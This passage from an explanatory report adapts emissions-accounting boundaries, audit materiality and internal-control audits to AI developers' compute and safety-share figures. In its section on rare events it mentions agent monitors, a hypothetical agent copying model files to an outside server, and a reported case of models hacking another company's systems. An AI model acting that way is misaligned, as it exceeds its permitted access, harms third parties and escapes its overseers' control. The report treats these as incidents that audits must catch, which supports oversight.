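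The choice of boundary can distort a share even more than a total. Suppose Tern used 6 units for safety research, all in its own cluster. Its safety share would be 30% under operational control, 10% under equity share and 3.3% under the use rule.

### How leases change the totals

The table treats the rented compute as a service. If Tern leased particular servers instead, the Protocol's rules on leased assets would apply. Under equity share or financial control, the lessee counts assets held under a finance lease, which gives it substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership, but not those held under an operating lease, the Protocol's term for ordinary renting. Under operational control, the lessee normally counts both because it runs the assets.

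| Rule | Service contract | Operating lease | Finance lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Operational control | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Use | 180 | 180 | 180 |

The difference between a service and a lease can be slight. A contract for any 10,000 chips of a certain type is probably a service, but a contract for the racks in one hall, which the customer runs as it likes, is probably a lease. The Protocol's lease categories also predate current American accounting rules, so companies have to reclassify their leases under the older definitions, as Deloitte's *7.1 Overview* explains. Tern could therefore move 60 units in or out of its total by redrafting a contract, without changing how it runs any job.

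### The Protocol's own revision

GHG Protocol and the International Organization for Standardization are rewriting these rules together. The drafts in *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) would abolish equity share, which only 2% of companies reporting emissions through the disclosure platform CDP used in 2023. They recommend financial control and define it as whatever the company consolidates in its financial statements. When that gives an incomplete picture, the company should separately report the other operations it runs. If Tern's accounts did not consolidate the joint venture, its main total would be 20, and 40% of the venture's emissions would appear in Scope 3 as an investment.

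The draft would keep operational control as an alternative but redefine it. The test would change from "full authority" to the "power or practical ability" to direct an operation's policies, processes or daily activities, particularly those that affect emissions, regardless of who legally owns it. If several parties are involved, the one with the greatest power would count the operation.

This wording could raise Tern's compute figure from 20 to 180, because the activity that matters for compute is choosing which jobs run, and Tern does that on all the chips it uses. The answer could differ for emissions, because the partner and the cloud company control the cooling and the power supply. Anyone using the Protocol's definition for AI would therefore have to say which activity "control" refers to.

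The rules on leases are still undecided. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a July poll of 42 working group members. Thirteen wanted to count leased assets that appear on the lessee's balance sheet, nine wanted to count any asset the lessee has the right to use, and twelve wanted the method to depend on the company's boundary rule. Eight abstained. Short leases can stay off the balance sheet, so under the first option a nine-month lease of servers could be left out of Tern's main total. Members also worried that companies could reduce their Scope 1 and 2 figures by leasing assets they used to own, with no change in actual emissions.

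According to the software company Terrascope, the draft standard will go out for public comment in the second quarter of 2027, and the final version is due at the end of 2028. The 2004 rules apply until the final version is published.

### Hard cases

**Rented chips.** In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million of Google's AI chips. Google owns and runs the chips, but Anthropic decides what to run on them, so a figure for Anthropic's research needs the use rule. It also needs a rule for chips that Anthropic reserves but leaves idle, because counting reserved hours instead of used hours would include computing that Anthropic could have done but didn't.

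The chain can be longer, as at the data centre in Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe developed the site, Oracle leased it, and OpenAI uses the computing power. A member of the GHG Protocol's working group asked how to divide emissions among an owner, a leaseholder and an end user, and the secretariat put off such cases until the group had settled the general approach.

A compute boundary should be based on the chips, because joint ownership of a data centre doesn't always mean joint ownership of the compute in it. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would own 20% of a joint venture for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital owning the rest, and would lease all of the facilities. The venture pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections. If Meta fills the buildings with its own servers, the venture complicates Meta's emissions figure but not its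 chip-hours.

**Inference sold through a partner.** Amazon runs Anthropic's Claude models on its own servers and sells access to them through its Bedrock service. Amazon's documentation has said that the models' developers cannot see customers' prompts or the service's logs. If so, Anthropic cannot count those customers' agents from its own logs, and a figure about Anthropic's research should exclude them anyway. A figure for all the compute that runs Claude should include these agents' compute on a separate line, much as a company's Scope 3 emissions include those from the use of products it has sold.

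OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday depends on whose agents and whose workdays are counted. Suppose 1,000 employees use 3,100 agent-workdays in a day, and 200 contractors use another 900. Leaving out the contractors and their agents gives 3.1, and including both gives 3.3. Including the contractors' agents but not the contractors gives 4.0, which is wrong, and this could easily happen if the agent figure came from system logs and the headcount from payroll.

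Ownership is also a poor guide to which agents a developer should count. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Under equity share, Meta would count 49% of Scale's agents, including those working for other customers. Under the use rule, it would count only those working on Meta's projects.

**Compute spent on a partner's model.** Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next foundation models would be based on Google's Gemini. If Google's staff train a version for Apple on Google's chips, Google directs the work and Apple gets the model. The compute belongs in Google's figure if the rule is based on who directs the work, and in Apple's if it is based on who benefits. But Google's researchers may also learn something useful from the work, and reporting this compute separately avoids having to guess how much they learn.

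### Double counting and omission

The combined total can be wrong even when each company follows its own rule correctly. Tern's partner owns 60% of the joint venture and operates it. If Tern uses equity share and the partner uses operational control, they report 40 and 100, so the total is 140 units when only 100 exist. If they swap rules, Tern reports nothing and the partner reports 60, so the total omits 40 units.

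Double counting matters as soon as someone adds companies' reports together, although Climate Leaders thought it might not matter in voluntary reports if companies disclose their rule. For example, Chan and colleagues suggested that governments might publish only industry-wide totals, and a reader of such a total could not find the error.

The closest precedent concerns electricity in shared data centres, where a vendor runs the cooling and power equipment and clients install their own servers. BSR's *GHG Emissions Accounting, Renewable Energy Purchases, and Zero-Carbon Reporting* (2017) found that vendors and clients interpreted operational control differently. Sometimes both reported the same electricity in Scope 2, and it could also happen that neither did. BSR, a nonprofit that works with companies on sustainability, recommended that vendors count the electricity used by the building's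 equipment and clients count what their servers use. It wanted one rule for the whole industry, because a separate choice in each contract would make double counting more likely.

The clients behind that paper had a commercial reason to settle the matter. If both parties counted the same electricity in Scope 2, only the owner of the renewable-energy certificates could claim it was carbon-free. AI developers have no comparable reason to look for missing compute, and some would probably be happy to leave it uncounted.

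Contracts can help settle who reports which compute. The Chancery Lane Project's *Allocating Scope 1, 2 and 3 Emissions for Leased Assets* offers a model clause under which the lessee tells the lessor its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by a set deadline, and the lessor records them in its Scope 3. A cloud contract could similarly require the provider to state the developer's chip-hours each quarter and specify where each party reports them. The provider's statement would also help the practitioner, who needs confirmation from suppliers.

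### Restating earlier years

A growing company's boundary changes from year to year, which can make comparisons between its figures misleading even if each figure is correct. Under the Protocol, the company chooses a base year and recalculates that year's emissions after a significant structural change, such as a merger, a sale or outsourcing. Ordinary growth doesn't require recalculation, because it really does add emissions.

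Suppose Tern used 120 units under the use rule in 2025, 12 of them (10%) on safety. On 1 January 2026 it buys a smaller developer that used 40 units in 2025, 1 of them on safety. In 2026 the combined company uses 200 units, 17 of them (8.5%) on safety.

| | 2025 as published | 2025 restated | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 120 | 160 | 200 |
| Safety compute | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| Safety share | 10% | 8.1% | 8.5% |

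With the restatement, compute grew by 25% and the safety share rose slightly, whereas without it compute would seem to have grown by 67% and the safety share to have fallen.

SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. If SpaceX published a compute series starting in 2025, it would have to add xAI's compute for that year.

Changes of method and significant errors also trigger a restatement. A developer that adopts a better way to grade how far AI leads its research should regrade the earlier months. Otherwise, a jump in the index may only reflect the new grader. This could be harder than restating emissions, because fuel bills are generally still available after an acquisition, but a small company may not have kept the messages and documents that a grader needs. In that case the developer should probably publish the old and new series side by side for one period,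 without joining them.

The Protocol lets each company decide what counts as significant. The company must disclose its threshold, and the verifier checks that the company has kept to it. The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, requires a threshold of 5% or less, according to GHG Protocol. The company must also restate its figures whether the change raises or lowers them. A developer that restated only when doing so improved its safety share would break this rule.

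### Choosing a rule and writing it down

The right boundary depends on what users want to know. Equity share or financial control best suits investors who want to know which resources and liabilities come with their shares. Climate Leaders thought equity share would probably cover liabilities most completely, but warned that collecting data from operations a company doesn't control can be slow and expensive.

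Operational control suits managers, who can fairly answer only for what they run, and it gives the practitioner the easiest access to records. However, it makes completeness hard to check. A company's accounts are unlikely to list the facilities it operates, so the practitioner has little to compare the company's own list with.

Governments and researchers who worry about the pace of AI development mostly want to know how much compute a developer can direct at research, so the use rule seems clearly best for them. Cloud invoices provide some check that the figure is complete, though compute that an investor supplies free may not produce an invoice. A developer can also satisfy the figure's other users by publishing each part separately. If Tern reports that it used 20 units of its own, 100 in a venture it owns 40% of, and 60 from a cloud service, readers can work out all three totals.

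Before starting work, a practitioner needs the rule in writing, detailed enough that two people would include the same jobs. Tern's might read: "All chip-hours used between 1 July and 30 September 2026 on jobs chosen by Tern's staff or contractors, in the clusters and cloud accounts listed, excluding jobs run for paying customers." The list should give each cluster's owner and operator, the type of contract, and the dates it joined or left. Subsidiaries have to apply the same rule as their parent, or the total will mix several boundaries.

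The document also has to cover idle chips, partners' models, small exclusions and the threshold for restating earlier periods. The developer has to draw the boundary before it excludes minor sources, because otherwise it could call a rented cluster minor and never list it. In July, a member of the GHG Protocol's working group warned that companies might exclude minor sources before drawing the boundary, and the Protocol's secretariat replied that the boundary comes first.

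Finally, the practitioner needs to know who holds the records for each item and whether she may see them. Under the use rule, 160 of Tern's 180 units ran on machines that other companies operate. Before she agrees to give an opinion on the 180, she should find out whether their contracts let her see the records.

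## How large an error has to be before it matters

An error is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions that users make with the figure. Corbel's practitioner used 5% of the company's emissions, or 700 tonnes, as a first estimate of how large such an error would be. But she also treated an error of 690 tonnes as material, because the company was close to a target it had promised to meet.

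Auditors think about users as a group, so an error that would matter only to one unusual reader doesn't count. They may also assume that users know something about business, read the accounts carefully, and understand that estimates are uncertain.

### How auditors choose the number

Auditors usually start with a percentage of a benchmark, which is a total that users of the accounts watch. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010) gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body, though an auditor may choose more or less. Suppose Corbel has revenue of $200 million and a pre-tax profit of $20 million. Its auditor could set materiality at $1 million (5% of profit) or $2 million (1% of revenue). She would probably choose $1 million, because investors care most about profit. For a company whose profit varies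 widely from year to year, revenue may be a better benchmark.

American auditors follow similar rules from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires auditors to express materiality as a specific amount when planning the work, and to set lower amounts for items where smaller errors would influence investors, such as dealings between the company and its directors.

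She can't look only for errors above $1 million. If each of ten accounts contained an undetected error of $300,000 in the same direction, the total would be wrong by $3 million. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 320* (2026) calls this aggregation risk. To reduce it, auditors plan their tests around a smaller amount, called performance materiality (or tolerable misstatement in the American rules). The standards don't fix its size, but firms commonly use between half and three quarters of materiality. Corbel's auditor might choose $700,000.

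The auditor might also decide that errors below $50,000 are clearly trivial and leave them off her list. Clearly trivial errors must be far smaller than the size at which an error becomes material, so that even many of them together would make no difference. If she is unsure whether an error is trivial, she must list it.

Suppose she then finds three problems, all of which overstate profit. Corbel recorded a $250,000 sale a year early. Its allowance for customers who won't pay is, in her judgement, $300,000 too low. And in a sample covering a tenth of the company's stock by value, she finds errors of $25,000, which she projects to $250,000 for all the stock. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 450* (2026) classes these as factual, judgemental and projected misstatements. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* also requires her to count her best estimate of the total error, so she adds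 $250,000 for the stock, not the $25,000 she found in the sample.

The errors on the list total $800,000, which is below $1 million but leaves room for only $200,000 of errors that she hasn't found. She would either ask Corbel to correct the errors or do more work herself. If Corbel corrected only the errors that made its profit look too low, she would have to consider whether its managers were biased.

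She also has to be careful about letting errors cancel out. If Corbel overstated both its revenue and its costs by $5 million, its profit would be right, but anyone using the revenue figure would be misled. Offsetting errors within a single account can be acceptable, although finding errors in both directions suggests there may be more.

### Why a percentage isn't enough

According to the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, a growing number of companies in the late 1990s were using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained that they deliberately recorded errors just below a percentage ceiling and then said the errors were too small to matter. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes him as saying, "Materiality is not a bright line cutoff of three or five percent."

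The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), a statement of staff views and not a binding rule, considers a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%, and whose managers and auditor conclude that anything under 5% is immaterial. The staff had no objection to using 5% as a first step, but they wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

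Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share. It earns $0.98 and reports $1.00. The error is only 2%, but it hides a missed forecast, which can move the share price a great deal. A small error can also turn a loss into a profit, hide a breach of a loan agreement, earn managers a bonus or conceal an illegal payment. In each case the percentage is a poor guide because users react to whether the figure falls above or below some threshold.

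The SEC staff also treated intent as evidence of materiality, though not conclusive evidence. If managers deliberately misstate earnings by 1%, they presumably think that 1% will make a difference to someone. A deliberate error can break the US law on keeping accurate books even if it is immaterial, and the auditor may have to make sure the audit committee knows about it.

The drawback of this approach is that it depends on the auditor's judgement, which she can use to excuse errors as well as condemn them. For example, under ISA 450 an auditor may accept a classification error that exceeds her materiality level if it affects no important ratio or subtotal. An auditor anxious to keep a client could use this discretion too freely.

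### Why emissions regulators fixed a number

The European Union's Emissions Trading System requires operators of power stations and large factories to surrender one allowance for each tonne they emit. Its rules for verifiers, in Commission Implementing Regulation 2018/2067, set the materiality threshold at 5% of reported emissions for installations that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2% for larger ones. The threshold is 22,500 tonnes for a plant that reports 450,000 tonnes and 12,000 for one that reports 600,000. At €70 an allowance, those thresholds are worth about €1.6 million and €840,000.

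California, which also runs an emissions market, requires 95% accuracy in its mandatory facility reports. The verifier adds up the discrepancies, omissions and misreporting and divides the sum by the total reported emissions that the market covers. If the result is more than 5%, the report contains a material misstatement. Production data get a separate 5% test because the state uses them to decide how many free allowances a factory receives.

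Emissions regulators could set a fixed materiality threshold because they knew what the reported figure was for. Each tonne costs every operator the same, so an error has a price, and the regulator can decide how much mispricing to tolerate. A common threshold also treats competitors equally. Without one, an operator could look for the verifier with the loosest standard of materiality, which is a serious temptation when operators choose and pay their verifiers. It is also much easier for an accreditation body to check whether a verifier applied a 5% threshold than whether the verifier exercised good judgement.

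Operators still have to correct known errors that fall below the fixed 5% limit. In the EU, they must correct the errors that verifiers find, and a verifier can treat an error below the limit as material because of its nature or circumstances. In California, an operator that refuses to fix a correctable error gets an adverse statement, however small the error. The limits therefore mainly govern errors that nobody has found or can correct, so the SEC staff's objection to a purely numerical test applies less strongly to them.

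### A share of compute

A practitioner checking the safety figure has to set her error limit as a percentage of that figure, not of the developer's total chip-hours. In the earlier example, 1.2 million of a developer's 20 million chip-hours, or 6%, went to safety. A limit of 5% of the total would be 1 million chip-hours, so she could accept the figure even if five sixths of the safety work didn't exist. Taking 5% of the safety figure instead gives a limit of 60,000 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the total.

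If a developer misclassifies 200,000 chip-hours of capability work (1% of its total compute) as safety work, the reported safety share rises from 6% to 7%, an increase of a sixth. Leaving the same amount of capability work out of its records raises the share only from 5.94% to 6%, about a seventeenth as much. For this figure, the practitioner should therefore spend most of her time checking how the developer sorted its jobs and whether it left out any safety work, since omitting safety work has nearly as large an effect as misclassifying the same amount of work.

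Some jobs will not clearly belong in either category. Suppose jobs worth 100,000 chip-hours could reasonably go in either one under the developer's rules, and the developer counted half of them as safety. The true share could then be anywhere from 5.75% to 6.25%, up to 0.25 points from the reported 6%. That is within a limit of 0.3 points, but it leaves little room for actual mistakes. If the doubtful jobs came to 200,000 chip-hours, the verifier could not give a clean conclusion until the developer tightened its rules or reported those jobs separately.

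An error below the limit can also reverse the reported trend. If the share was 5.9% in the previous quarter and the developer reports 6.0% instead of the correct 5.8%, a fall appears as a rise.

### A figure near a trigger

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. An error of just over 3% would change the duties of a developer that reports 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while even a 50% error would not change those of a developer that reports 4 × 10^24.

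The conversion from chip-hours to FLOP could easily be wrong by that much. In the same example, assuming the jobs ran at 30% of the chips' top speed when they reached 40% would make the reported total a quarter too low. The true total could then be above the trigger whenever the reported one is above 7.5 × 10^24.

A safety margin seems more practical than a materiality limit that shrinks as the figure approaches the trigger. A shrinking limit soon becomes impossible to meet, because with a trigger of 10^25, a developer at 9.99 × 10^24 would need a measurement accurate to 0.1%. If the reported figure can be 10% too low, a regulator could instead treat every developer that reports more than 9 × 10^24 as having reached the trigger. Developers with better measurements could earn a smaller margin. The margin would also reduce the temptation to report a number just under the trigger.

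Materiality is harder to apply to estimates of speedup. Suppose a safety policy required new precautions once AI doubled the pace of progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, 1.9 times, is just short of that, but the confidence interval reaches 2.8. A practitioner might conclude that METR followed its own method, but she couldn't say whether the pace had doubled. With a range this wide, the choice of materiality limit hardly matters.

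### A count of rare events

If Anthropic's online monitor had blocked 5% more agent decisions than the company reported, the true rate would be about one in 45,000 instead of one in 47,000. Probably no one would act differently on learning this, so a 5% error limit may be stricter than users need.

Anthropic has a second monitoring system, which reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers, according to Mint. Omitting one of those 50 from a report would be an error of 2%. The omission wouldn't matter if the case was a false alarm, but if an agent had tried to copy the model's own files to an outside server, that would probably be the most important fact in the report.

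In September, Ghaffary reported that OpenAI had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If a developer had a hundred incidents and left only that one off its list, the list would be 99% complete but badly misleading. Percentages don't work at all when a developer reports zero incidents and the true number is one.

Auditors call an error material by nature when its kind makes it matter, even if it is small, and they admit that they can't design tests to find every such error. A random sample would almost certainly miss a single case among a billion decisions. The practitioner can do better with a completeness test, which takes serious cases from the security team's tickets or other companies' complaints and checks that the count includes them. The criteria have to define in advance which kinds of event are serious.

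### Writing materiality into the criteria

Criteria for the 6% safety share might read: "The intended users are governments and researchers who compare how developers divide their research compute. An error is material if it changes the share by more than 0.3 percentage points, reverses the direction of change since the last quarter, or is deliberate. The developer will correct every error found above 3,000 chip-hours." The practitioner could plan tests around, for example, 45,000 chip-hours, which is three quarters of the 0.3-point limit.

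Other figures would need different limits. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Figure | Limit by size | Material at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of compute | 5% of the share | Reversed trend, deliberate misclassification |
| Training compute | 10% | An error that moves the total across a legal trigger |
| Speedup | None until there is an agreed method | Leaving out the range around the estimate |
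| Rate of blocked decisions | 10% | Leaving out a whole platform or type of agent |
| Serious incidents | None | Any missing case |

The assurance report should state the limit above which an error counts as material. Auditors of listed companies in Britain publish this limit and how they chose it, whereas American auditors generally don't. A reader who knows that the limit was 0.3 percentage points will give little weight to a rise from 6.0% to 6.2%.

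### Nobody yet knows which decisions the figures will serve

A serious objection to this approach is that materiality depends on users' decisions, and nobody has said what they would do differently if a developer's safety share were 5% instead of 7%. Anthropic published its figures for the public, governments and outside researchers, and said that "the public needs more information" as the world considers slowing AI development. That is a reason to publish, but a practitioner can't tell from it how accurate the figures must be. A limit of 0.3 points relies on a 5% threshold taken from accounting and emissions trading, where people worked out over many years what the numbers were for.

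An error may also matter to some users and not others. If a developer leaves out 10% of its compute every quarter, a researcher studying growth is unaffected because the growth rate stays the same, but a government applying a legal threshold could reach the wrong decision. Auditors deal with this by considering the common needs of users as a group, but a company's investors are a far more uniform group than the readers of Anthropic's post.

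Auditors don't know what each investor will do, but they know the kind of decision investors face (whether to buy, hold or sell), and share price reactions to company news give them some evidence of what matters. Public bodies are perhaps a closer comparison for AI figures. According to ISA 320, legislators and regulators are often the main users of public bodies' accounts, the decisions need not be economic, and the law influences what counts as material. A government that wanted AI figures could also influence what counts as material by saying what it would use them for.

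In the meantime, a practitioner could report how accurate a figure is without saying whether that is accurate enough. She might write that she found errors of 40,000 chip-hours, that the developer corrected them, and that she estimates any remaining error at under 0.3 points. Users could then apply their own limits. She would still have to choose a level of precision when planning the work, but a poor choice would do less harm because readers could see it.

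The objection is weakest for training compute, where the AI Act already attaches consequences to a number, and strongest for the safety share. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic itself cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of a developer's focus on safety, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing much compute. Halving the permitted error would not make the share a better measure of that focus.

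## Auditing the controls behind a figure under Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404

Corbel's practitioner could go through all 24 of its gas bills, but a developer's compute for one quarter might consist of millions of jobs, and she could recheck only a small part of them. For the rest she has to rely on the system that recorded and sorted them, so she needs evidence that the system works. Auditors of large American companies have the same problem with sales and payments. Since 2004 the law has required them to give an opinion on both the company's accounts and its internal controls, which are the procedures that prevent or detect errors in what it reports.

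### What Section 404 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 404(a), a company's managers must state each year whether its controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of the financial year. Under Section 404(b), its auditor must examine the same controls and give her own opinion. (The Act also makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' reports personally.)

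Section 404(a) applies to every public company, but many are exempt from 404(b). GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists the exemptions. Companies are exempt if they have less than $75 million of publicly held shares, or if they have less than $100 million in revenue and less than $700 million of publicly held shares. "Emerging growth companies", which have revenue below $1.235 billion, are exempt for up to five years after listing.

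Managers and auditors need criteria for judging whether controls are effective, and most American companies take them from COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations. Its framework has five components. The control environment is the attitude of managers and the board to accuracy. Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, and control activities are the checks themselves. Information and communication means getting people the data they need for the checks, and monitoring means finding out whether the checks still work. Control over financial reporting is only one element of internal control as COSO defines it, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019). A developer could therefore use the same framework for its compute figures.

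### From the figure down to the controls

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for these audits, prescribes a top-down method. The auditor starts with the accounts, picks out the lines where a material error is reasonably possible, and looks for the controls that address that error, rather than testing every control the company has.

Suppose Corbel had to comply with 404(b). Its auditor has set materiality at $1 million, so its $200 million of revenue is clearly material. For each assertion about revenue, she asks what could go wrong. For example, Corbel might record a sale before the tiles leave the warehouse and so count the revenue in the wrong year.

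Next she performs a walkthrough. She follows one order from the customer's email to the ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each step she asks people what they do, and what they do when something looks wrong. She learns that the billing software issues an invoice only after the warehouse has scanned the pallet, but that a clerk can issue invoices by hand when the scanner is broken, and that the finance manager compares these manual invoices with the delivery notes every month.

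She then tests the **design** of the manager's review, meaning whether it would catch a material error if a competent person followed the instructions exactly. If he follows up only differences above $2 million, the review fails this test, however carefully he does it. If he follows up all differences above $20,000, she next tests its **operation**, meaning whether he really does this and has the skill and authority to do it properly. AS 2201 ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest as asking, observing, inspecting documents and redoing the control, and asking alone is never enough. A signed review sheet shows only that the manager signed it, so the auditor might compare one month's invoices and delivery notes herself.

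An occasional lapse doesn't necessarily make a control ineffective. If two controls guard against the same error, the auditor can test just one, unless the company needs both. An automated check generally carries less risk than a manual one if the company controls who can change the software. The auditor has to vary her tests from year to year to keep them unpredictable.

### Deficiencies and material weaknesses

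A control deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control doesn't allow staff to prevent or detect errors in good time during their normal work. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error getting into the accounts undetected. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting.

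The severity of a lapse depends on the errors it could have allowed. Suppose the finance manager was on leave from October to December, nobody did his review, and the clerk issued $3 million of invoices by hand. Even if every invoice was correct, Corbel probably had a material weakness at the end of the year, because an error of more than $1 million could easily have gone unnoticed. It would not have had one if another check, such as a comparison with customers' payments, was precise enough to catch an error of that size. If the clerk had issued only $400,000 of invoices, those invoices could not have overstated revenue by more than that, and the lapse would be a significant deficiency at most. Understatements have no such limit, since the omitted sales could be of any size.

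A single material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts are correct. The auditor doesn't have to search for less severe deficiencies. If the company restricts her work, she must disclaim an opinion or withdraw. That rule is stricter than the ones for Corbel's emissions, which allow a qualified conclusion when some evidence is missing.

### What the control audits cost

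Auditors don't bill separately for the control opinion, so estimates of its cost are indirect. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change for 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for a trial run. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all companies.

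Internal costs are often larger. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, which GAO cites, companies with one location spent about $700,000 a year on average, and those with ten or more spent $1.6 million. These costs also cover the managers' own assessment, so exempting a company from 404(b) would remove only part of them.

The cost is proportionally highest for small companies. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* cites an early GAO report, which found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, against 13 cents for those worth over $1 billion. For a developer with billions in revenue, the fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

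### Whether the control audits worked

The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt many more companies, contains the most recent figures. The restatement rates leave out emerging growth companies.

| Publicly held shares | Control opinion from the auditor? | Managers report ineffective controls (2021–24) | Company later restates accounts for a material error (2021–23) |
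|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million or more | Yes | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| $75–700 million | Mostly | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| Mostly under $75 million | No | 41.8% | 5.4% |

Companies without a control audit report ineffective controls far more often and take longer to fix them. Of those with ineffective controls in 2024, 69% had reported the same in each of the three previous years, compared with 11% of the largest companies. But small companies have fewer accounting staff, so some of this gap would exist whatever the auditors did. The difference in restatements between the two smaller groups is slight. Many exempt companies have little or no revenue, and such companies tend to restate less, so the difference might otherwise be larger.

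Managers and auditors almost never disagree about whether controls are effective, and SEC staff found two cases in the whole dataset. Managers usually hear the auditor's findings before they write their own assessment, though, so this agreement doesn't show that the auditor adds nothing.

Auditors' opinions on internal controls are poor early warnings of misstatements and fraud. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts, which found that only 34% had received an adverse control opinion during the misstated period or the year before. The other 66% had a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. A 2017 study of 127 frauds found that auditors had reported a material weakness beforehand in 36 of them.

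Comparisons between similar companies on either side of the exemption are more informative. Peter Iliev (2010) found that small companies subject to the requirement had higher audit costs and lower share returns than exempt companies of similar size. SEC staff took a more favourable view in 2011, when Congress asked whether to exempt companies with $75–250 million of publicly held shares. They concluded that auditors' tests had revealed deficiencies that managers had not disclosed, and found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection (Claims Journal, 2011).

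In 2020, the SEC exempted many companies with under $100 million in revenue from control audits. In a 2024 working paper, Jennifer McCallen and colleagues compared them with companies that still had to comply. Far fewer of the newly exempt companies had control audits, but the researchers found no significant difference in the weaknesses that managers disclosed or in the quality of the accounts. This is the best evidence against the requirement, but companies with low revenue often have simple accounts. The exempt companies had also been through control audits before, and may keep the good habits they learned for years.

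Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that the Act "too often prioritizes process over performance", and singled out 404(b) for criticism. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose a control audit in 2024, which suggests that most managers don't think it is worth the money. But managers don't gain from the general trust that audits create in the market, and some may prefer not to be checked.

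### The 2026 proposal

Under the SEC's proposal of May 2026, Section 404(b) would apply only to companies that have had at least $2 billion of publicly held shares for two years running and have filed reports with the SEC for at least five years. The change would exempt 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that now have to comply. The remaining companies would account for 93.5% of the market by value of publicly held shares.

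The five-year rule is harder to defend than the size limit. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC to oppose the proposal, pointed out that it would exempt GE Vernova, an energy company with $144 billion of publicly held shares, because the company became independent of General Electric too recently. The proposal was not yet final in early November, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026). Another law firm, A&O Shearman, expected final rules on the SEC's main proposals in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

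If the proposal passes, an AI developer that goes public could avoid a mandatory control audit for its first five years, whatever its size. Even under the current rules, the audit would cover compute records only where they affect the accounts. The audit might test how the company separates research costs from the cost of serving customers, but the accounts don't divide research compute between safety and capability work.

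### A control map for the safety share

The same method works on the earlier example of a developer that reports 1.2 million of its 20 million chip-hours, or 6%, as safety research, with an error limit of 0.3 percentage points, or 60,000 chip-hours. The practitioner works back from the published number to the jobs, but the steps are easier to follow in the order the records are created.

| Step | Control | How it could fail |
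|---|---|---|
| Job submitted | Chips accept jobs only through the scheduler | Engineers log in to a machine directly, or a new cluster has no scheduler yet |
| Project tag | Scheduler rejects jobs without a valid tag; project leads review their jobs monthly | A researcher copies an old script with the wrong tag, and the lead approves the list unread |
| Scheduler record | Daily comparison of recorded hours with the hours the chips were running | Crashed jobs drop out, and the comparison ignores gaps that are too large |
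| Classification | Someone outside the project applies the written criteria, and a second person repeats it for large projects | The classifier's manager wants a higher share, or a project changes purpose after classification |
| Monthly total | Finance adds up the records separately and compares the result with cloud invoices | Both teams use the same faulty query |
| Published number | Someone who didn't prepare the figure traces it to the approved totals and checks its definition and period | An executive adjusts it after the check |

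For the walkthrough, the practitioner might follow a job that ran on 500 chips for 40 hours, using 20,000 chip-hours. Three jobs of that size in the wrong category would reach the error limit. She might find that an engineer launched the job with a script from a finished safety project, and that the script still contained the old project's tag. The scheduler accepted the job because the tag was valid. Its automatic check prevents missing tags but not wrong ones, so the project leads' monthly review has to catch those.

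Suppose the review is well designed, but two leads skipped it all quarter and their projects account for 90,000 chip-hours of reported safety work. If all of that work was capability research, the share would be too high by 0.45 points, which exceeds the limit. Unless the people who classify projects also look at individual jobs, the skipped reviews are probably a material weakness. The share could also be too low, because the leads of capability projects may have missed safety jobs anywhere in the other 18.8 million chip-hours.

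The practitioner could test classification by classifying some projects herself without seeing the developer's answers. Frequent disagreement might mean that the staff are careless or that the criteria are vague, and no control can fix vague criteria.

### An opinion on the controls or on the number

Testing controls reduces the work needed on the figure itself. In the earlier audit-risk example, inherent risk was 80% and control risk was 50%, so the practitioner's own procedures had to catch seven out of eight material errors. If her tests justified lowering control risk to 10%, only 8% of such figures would reach her with a material error, and she would need to catch just three out of eight to keep audit risk at 5%.

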